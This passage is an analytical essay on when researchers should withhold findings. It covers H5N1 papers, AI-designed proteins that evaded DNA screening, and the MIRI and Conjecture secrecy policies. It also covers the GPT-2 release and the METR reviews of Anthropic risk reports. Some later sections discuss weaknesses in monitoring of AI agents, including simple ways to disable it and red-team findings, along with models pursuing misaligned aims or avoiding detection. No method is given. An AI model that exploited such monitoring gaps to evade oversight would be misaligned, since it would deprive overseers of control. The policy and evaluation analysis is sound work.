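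Valsorda writes that practitioners had no serious concerns about the curves even before this discovery, but that speculation had harmed confidence in sound cryptography. An explanation in 2000 could have prevented most of the speculation. By the time people asked, the engineers no longer remembered what they had done, so even a willing agency could not have answered them. Organizations that withhold information should at least keep good records so they can later show what they did.

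### Bird flu and designed proteins

In 2011 two teams submitted papers on the H5N1 bird flu virus to the journals *Science* and *Nature*. Ron Fouchier led one team in the Netherlands, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other at the University of Wisconsin. Both had made viruses that spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as a model for human transmission. H5N1 rarely infects people, but about 60 percent of those known to have caught it had died. The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), an independent panel of experts, whether the journals should publish the work in full.

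The board unanimously recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions without the methods and details that would let someone repeat the experiments. Its members called this unprecedented in the life sciences and compared their position to that of nuclear physicists in the 1940s. The recommendation was not binding, but the journals delayed publication, and in January 2012 the researchers paused some of their experiments for 60 days. The National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013) reprints the official statements.

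The recommendation depended on finding a way to give the missing details to health officials and researchers who needed them. In February a World Health Organization meeting of 22 participants concluded that nobody could set up such a system quickly enough. It would have required agreement on who qualified, who would decide, and how to keep the details confidential across many countries. Some participants observed that a knowledgeable scientist could work out the missing parts, because the methods were not new. The teams had received their virus samples through the organization's international network, so withholding the results would also have strained relations with the countries that supplied them.

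This put the two panels in conflict. Anthony Fauci, whose institute had funded both projects, attributed the WHO panel's different conclusion to new data and asked the board to reconsider, according to MDedge's *Controversy over H5N1 flu continues*. In March the board reviewed revised manuscripts and voted unanimously for publishing Kawaoka's paper in full. It voted 12 to 6 for publishing Fouchier's data, methods and conclusions after further clarifications.

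The NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives both sides' reasons. The majority concluded that the papers would not enable misuse in the near term, could help officials monitor the virus, and would support the international cooperation that pandemic preparedness requires. The minority thought that Fouchier's paper would enable misuse "immediately and directly", and that health officials lacked the surveillance systems to benefit from it soon. Outsiders cannot fully check the board's reversal, because the board also relied on unpublished data and a classified briefing.

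In April, Francis Collins, the director of the US National Institutes of Health, announced that full publication could go forward (Medical Xpress, 2012), and both papers appeared by the end of June. No one is publicly known to have misused them. This is only weak evidence that the majority was right, because the catastrophe the minority feared could be worth preventing even if it was very unlikely.

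Both sides of the board wanted a secure way to share sensitive results with people who had a legitimate need for them. A version of this accompanied a paper that Microsoft researchers and colleagues published in *Science* in October 2025. Companies that make DNA to order screen the requests for dangerous sequences. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025) reported that AI tools could redesign proteins of concern so that the screening software missed them.

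Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* describes how the researchers worked confidentially for ten months with DNA companies, biosecurity organizations and others to develop and distribute software patches. They published only after the patches were widely in use. They took this approach from computer security, where people often keep a newly found flaw secret until there is a fix. When the researchers asked government agencies and outside experts how much to reveal, some urged full openness so that others could reproduce the work, while others urged restraint.

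They settled on managed access, giving sensitive material only to approved people. The paper presents the findings, while a nonprofit called IBBIS holds the restricted data and code, sorted into tiers by hazard. Applicants state their identity, affiliation and intended use, a committee of biosecurity experts reviews the request, and those approved sign a nondisclosure agreement. IBBIS can release material when the risk subsides, and Microsoft gave it an endowment to keep the system running.

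Microsoft contrasts this with "relying on secrecy", but it is a limited form of secrecy. Its main advantage over a redacted paper is that independent scientists can still check the work, so it preserves some of Merton's organized skepticism. However, a committee decides who can check it. Scientists without a recognized institution may find it harder to qualify, and those who qualify cannot freely discuss everything they find.

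### Which of these conditions does AI research share?

| Case | Who had the result | How soon others could find it | Was there a defense? | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission, 1939 | Teams in New York and Paris | Within weeks | No | Each team |
| Fission, 1940 | A few American groups | Uncertain; Germany got graphite wrong | No | Physicists and journal editors |
| Public-key methods | GCHQ | About six years | The method was itself protective | The agency |
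| H5N1 papers | Two teams and their reviewers | Probably soon, as the methods were known | Partial: surveillance and vaccines | Researchers and journals, on official advice |
| AI-designed proteins | Microsoft and its partners | Uncertain | Yes: software patches | The researchers, with outside advice |

Secrecy was most useful when it gave someone time to act. Microsoft and its partners used the delay to distribute patches. GCHQ's secrecy lasted far longer, but it did not stop others from inventing the same methods.

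AI research partly resembles fission research in 1940, because only a few organizations can afford to train the most capable models. A result that requires such a model may stay secret for some time. But outsiders can find many important ideas in AI without a large budget, as they could in public-key cryptography. Someone who finds a way around a released model's safeguards should expect other users to find it too. A lab that suddenly stops publishing on a subject may also alert its competitors, as the absence of fission papers alerted Flerov.

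A company that learns of a flaw in its own AI model can often fix it before describing it publicly, much as the DNA companies updated their software. But it cannot fix copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. A patch also does not help when the dangerous result is a better way to train powerful systems, because the danger comes from other developers using that method.

AI research differs most from the fission and H5N1 cases in who decides whether to publish. Breit's committee served several institutions whose members feared a common enemy. The NSABB heard from health and security experts and published the dissenters' reasons. Frontier labs usually decide alone whether to release their findings, and they compete with the companies that would read those findings.

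## Should AI safety researchers withhold their findings?

Some AI safety researchers withhold their findings mainly for safety rather than profit. They fear that a discovery about how AI systems learn or pursue goals would also help someone build a more powerful system before anyone knows how to control it. Critics within the field reply that secrecy makes safety research worse.

### The case for withholding

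The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "information hazard" in a 2011 paper that classified the ways true information can cause harm. Detailed data can be dangerous, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly virus, but so can a bare idea, such as the idea of a fission bomb before anyone had a design for one. Bostrom also described attention hazards, where pointing to information that is already available makes misuse more likely. He thought the best response was often to ignore the hazard rather than keep the information secret, because ignorance has dangers of its own.

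In 2017 Bostrom asked how openness would affect AI development. He expected that sharing code and scientific results would speed up progress and spread its benefits in the near term. He worried most about the last stages of a race to build AI far more capable than people. A lab that is a year ahead can spend months testing its system and still finish first. Publishing everything may cut that lead to weeks, and then the lab will probably lose if it stops to test. But openness also makes it less likely that a small group will monopolize AI. Bostrom favored partial openness, in which outsiders can contribute to a project's safety work and examine its plans and goals.

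The argument for secrecy here depends on which lab is ahead, because a lead improves safety only if the lab uses it to do safety work. If the lab would rush anyway, the public gains nothing from its secrecy.

Bostrom's partial openness is also hard to apply when safety research advances capabilities. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind showed that they could train an AI system on people's judgments about which of two behaviors was better. Several of them saw this as safety research, a way to give a system aims that nobody could write down as a formula. In 2022 OpenAI applied the method to language models. Its testers preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those from the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The method then helped make ChatGPT a successful product. Paul Christiano, who led the early work, has argued that it did little to speed up AI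 overall. Whether or not he is right, a technique that makes a model do what people want will usually increase demand for the model.

### Two policies of secrecy

In 2018, Nate Soares, the director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, announced that most of its new results would be "nondisclosed by default". MIRI would keep them internal unless it explicitly decided to release them, usually because it expected a specific benefit to safety. This policy reversed Merton's presumption that scientists should share their findings unless they have an excuse not to.

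Soares worried that a better understanding of how intelligent systems work might help others build them. He also wanted his researchers to follow an idea without first asking whether it would be safe to share. This second reason would apply even if most results turned out to be harmless.

In December 2020 the institute reported that the research directions behind the policy had largely failed, meaning that its leaders no longer had enough hope in them to make them its main focus. The secrecy may still have been justified, because research that fails to make AI safe can help make it powerful. But it gave outsiders little chance to point out problems during the work or to learn from the failure afterward.

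Conjecture, a London company founded in 2022 to work on alignment, published a much more detailed policy. It defined infohazards narrowly, as information that would bring forward artificial general intelligence, such as code or a theory that would let others train models faster. Conjecture wanted to hide even its interest in a technique that others had already published, since revealing it could create what Bostrom calls an attention hazard.

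Conjecture reasoned that secrets become harder to keep as more people learn them. If each of 30 employees has a 95 percent chance of keeping every secret, the chance that all of them do is 0.95^30, or about 21 percent. Even at 99 percent each, the chance is only 74 percent. The company therefore restricted knowledge internally as well, and sorted its projects into levels of secrecy.

| Level | Who may know | Who must agree to move it to the next level |
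|---|---|---|
| Secret | Individuals on a written list | Every project member and the infohazard coordinator |
| Private | Named groups, such as the company or another lab | Every project member, and a strong majority of trusted outsiders |
| Public | Anyone | |

Conjecture's policy made it much easier to restrict access to a project than to widen it. Anyone could ask for a new project to be secret, and the coordinator had to justify refusing. Staff were to start a project as secret if it could conceivably lead to progress in AI capabilities. Publishing a private project required unanimity and outside approval, so a single doubtful member could stop publication. The company defended this caution by saying that it could never take back what it had made public.

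The coordinator was Connor Leahy, who also ran the company. He had access to every secret, could veto new members of secret projects, and would decide whether someone had leaked on purpose, for which the penalty was dismissal. If he were accused, a colleague would judge the case, possibly with outside reviewers. Conjecture said the policy did not cover information that was merely embarrassing. That limit is important, but only people inside the company could tell whether Conjecture kept to it.

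Conjecture also told its staff to share secrets by word of mouth and keep them out of writing where possible. That makes leaks less likely, but the company might later be unable to explain what it had done, as happened to the NSA with its elliptic curves.

### What secrecy does to researchers' judgment

An alignment researcher who at first supported strong infohazard rules came to oppose them, and in 2023 he described the failures he had seen. His main complaint was that researchers who think an idea is too dangerous to share never hear that it is wrong, or that someone tried it years ago. Most clever ideas in machine learning do not work, and usually nobody can tell which ones do without testing them. Several times he had heard of an idea said to be dangerous because it would speed up AI, and on learning the details had recognized it as one that was already published and had produced mixed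 results.

He thought this error reinforced itself. People rarely search the literature thoroughly for an idea they do not intend to pursue, so they overestimate how easily they come up with dangerous ones. Claiming to have such an idea also raises a person's standing, because it makes them seem brilliant and responsible, and nobody can challenge the claim without seeing the idea. Leaders can make the same claim to avoid explaining their decisions.

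One remedy is to let a small group of trusted experts see everything, but he doubted that such a group could keep up with the requests or supply most of the insights the field needs. Einstein, for example, did some of his most important work while employed at a Swiss patent office, and would have been a poor candidate for a private circle of physics professors.

He would have accepted secrecy for a result that clearly advances capabilities, works on real systems at scale, is not already known to the field, and has no use for safety. But applying this standard requires experiments. A safety researcher who tests whether an idea makes training much faster is doing capabilities research, and if the test succeeds, the researcher has a dangerous result to guard.

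All this is the testimony of one person, who did not name the organizations or count the cases, and could hardly describe the ideas. He may have heard mainly about the weaker ideas, if people with dangerous ones told nobody. Still, the mechanism is plausible without his examples, because other researchers cannot use organized skepticism to correct a claim they are not allowed to see.

### GPT-2 and the beliefs behind the dispute

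OpenAI temporarily withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 when it announced the model in February 2019. The company feared that people would use the model to produce misleading news, spam and impersonations, so it published a paper but released only a small version, with 124 million parameters. It released a version with 355 million parameters in May and one with 774 million in August. In November it released the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, and said that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far.

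Many prominent researchers criticized the decision. *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research* (Whittlestone and Ovadya, 2019) cites the machine-learning researcher Zachary Lipton, who suggested that withholding the model was either futile or a disingenuous way to create hype. The charge of futility had some merit, since in August two graduate students, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, released their own replication of the full model. Leahy, then a student who had not yet founded Conjecture, had also attempted a replication but decided against releasing it after talking to OpenAI and others.

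OpenAI used the nine months to work with outside researchers on misuse and to build a detector that recognized the full model's text about 95 percent of the time. The detector was a modest achievement, since a 5 percent error rate would produce many mistakes across the volume of text on the internet. The lack of observed misuse is also inconclusive, because critics could say that the danger had been exaggerated, while OpenAI could say that people had been given time to prepare.

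Whittlestone and Ovadya argue that most people who disagree about withholding AI research value both openness and prudence. Some fear misuse most, while others fear that secrecy will concentrate power in a few rich laboratories and countries. They also disagree about whether withholding works. A determined group may build the same thing anyway, but even a short delay helps if someone uses it to prepare a defense. Those who expect much more dangerous systems soon have a reason to practice restraint early, even on a model that does not need it.

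OpenAI called the staged release of GPT-2 an experiment, and hoped it would start a discussion about how to publish more capable models. Someone could therefore think GPT-2 nearly harmless and still support the decision. Critics seem to have had the stronger case on how long the model could be kept from others and how much harm it would do, because others could copy it within months and the harm was hard to find.

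OpenAI gave up staged release with its next model, GPT-3. In 2020 it let customers use the model through its own servers, and it never published the weights. The political scientist Toby Shevlane later called this kind of arrangement "structured access". It lets a company cut off people who misuse a model, and it also lets the company charge for access.

### Could labs share only their safety results?

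An obvious compromise is to share safety results and keep capabilities results secret. Competitors might accept this even without much goodwill. In the earlier example of a race, the leader refused to share because its slower rival had more to gain. A method for detecting when a model is deceiving its users should not make either team faster, so the leader could share it without losing its advantage. If the leader cares at all about whether its rival's system is safe, it gains by sharing. Since each team still has a reason to hide its capabilities research, the agreement need not speed up AI development overall.

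The agreement breaks down when one result advances both safety and capabilities, as training on human judgments did. A lab that shared such a result would lose an advantage over its competitors, so it has a reason to classify the result as capabilities research. Its competitors would not know that the result existed. Even a pure safety result can affect competition, because a company that receives a good method for free can sell its product sooner if customers or regulators insist on safety.

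Some safety results also can't be understood without the secret details. Suppose a lab reports that its monitor catches nearly all of a model's sabotage attempts. Other researchers can't judge whether the monitor would work elsewhere without knowing something about the model and the attempts. Labs could publicly commit to sharing what they learn about safety, which would at least let people hold them to it, but someone would still have to look inside each company to check whether it had complied.

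### Who checks the safety claims?

Outside evaluators can inspect an AI company's work on the public's behalf if the company lets them. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI made a similar promise days later. But Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) cited two people familiar with the negotiations who said that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators working on their premises would carry trade secrets to rivals. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators and barring evaluators from working at two labs at once.

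In *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, Stan (2026) reports that, according to the sources, both companies wanted strict control until at least October 5, but Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed by October 8. The companies disputed parts of the sources' account. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before chose their own methods and decided what to publish, but that it kept a right to approve reports by new firms while they learned how its models work. OpenAI said that it did not want to approve whole reports, that it usually removed secret details, and that evaluators could say when the cuts were large.

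The fear of leaks is reasonable, because an evaluator with deep access would know things that are very valuable to competitors. But another person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that the information needed to judge a model's risk can overlap with what the labs regard as crucial intellectual property. The companies also choose their evaluators, who may want to be invited back.

A review published a week later shows what such access can achieve. Anthropic had claimed in a risk report that, as of July 2026, its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims of their own. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, read the company's internal version of the report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed with the claim as a best guess, but mainly because the models were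 not capable enough to cause one. They did not think the report came close to ruling out misaligned aims. They also thought, based on examples Anthropic had left out of the public version, that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

So someone who read only the public report would have thought the monitoring was better than it was, and an outside reader corrected that impression. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or cut parts of it, but METR reports that Anthropic made no cuts and that the company's comments changed none of the conclusions. The reviewers call their work relatively lightweight because they relied only on the internal report and had no wider access.

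Anthropic had a respectable reason for leaving specific weaknesses in its monitoring of AI agents out of its risk report. The monitoring did not cover all use of the agents, and there were simple ways to disable it. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post on the report's security content, explains that the company wanted to keep the details out of search indexes and training data, where a future model might learn them. A METR staff member had earlier spent three weeks attacking the monitoring system and found several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has since fixed. Publishing the unfixed ones would help only attackers and models trying to avoid detection.

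Confidential review therefore restores part of organized skepticism. A qualified critic sees the evidence and can disagree in public, as METR has done more than once. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that an earlier Anthropic report, on the risk that its models would automate research and development, did not adequately support its conclusion. But other scientists cannot check the critic. They have to trust METR's competence and its independence from a company that decides what METR may see, much as they would otherwise have to trust the company.

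More access does not remove this dependence. In October Anthropic gave six METR employees equipment, office space and the use of internal tools, but kept the power to require some redactions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Irene Solaiman, who led OpenAI's 2019 report on the release of GPT-2 and is now policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, responded that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Merton's policing by peers requires tests that another team can repeat, and giving six people access does not provide them.

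Government evaluators could be less dependent on the companies, but they answer to other officials. In November 2026, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at the US center for AI standards, an independent division of the Commerce Department, had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

### When two motives produce the same silence

METR's next report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), shows how hard it is to tell why a company withholds information. METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. This matters for safety because a lab that uses AI to build better AI might lose control of the process, but the same evidence would show competitors what works. The evaluators state that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. The company said it aimed to remove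 "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

Like OpenAI's silence about GPT-4, this reason is consistent with both a fear of a dangerous race and a wish to protect market share. Even people inside a company may not be able to separate the two motives, because if they believe their lab is the most careful, they can easily regard its commercial lead as good for the world. Whittlestone and Ovadya saw this problem in 2019 and wanted established procedures for publication decisions, so that labs could not cite the risk of misuse as an excuse for keeping advances to themselves.

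METR did obtain one useful protection, the right to tell readers when Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. It published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss, and it was free to give its overall conclusions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Readers therefore know that the company and its evaluator disagree about something important, but they cannot work out for themselves who is right.

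Some omissions are harder to justify on either ground. The public version of Anthropic's August report stated that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, by the consultant Brinsa (2026), reports that Anthropic was less sure in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it added that a figure above two was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The difference is small, and Anthropic may have considered its wording a fair summary, but disclosing its uncertainty could not have helped a rival train a better model.
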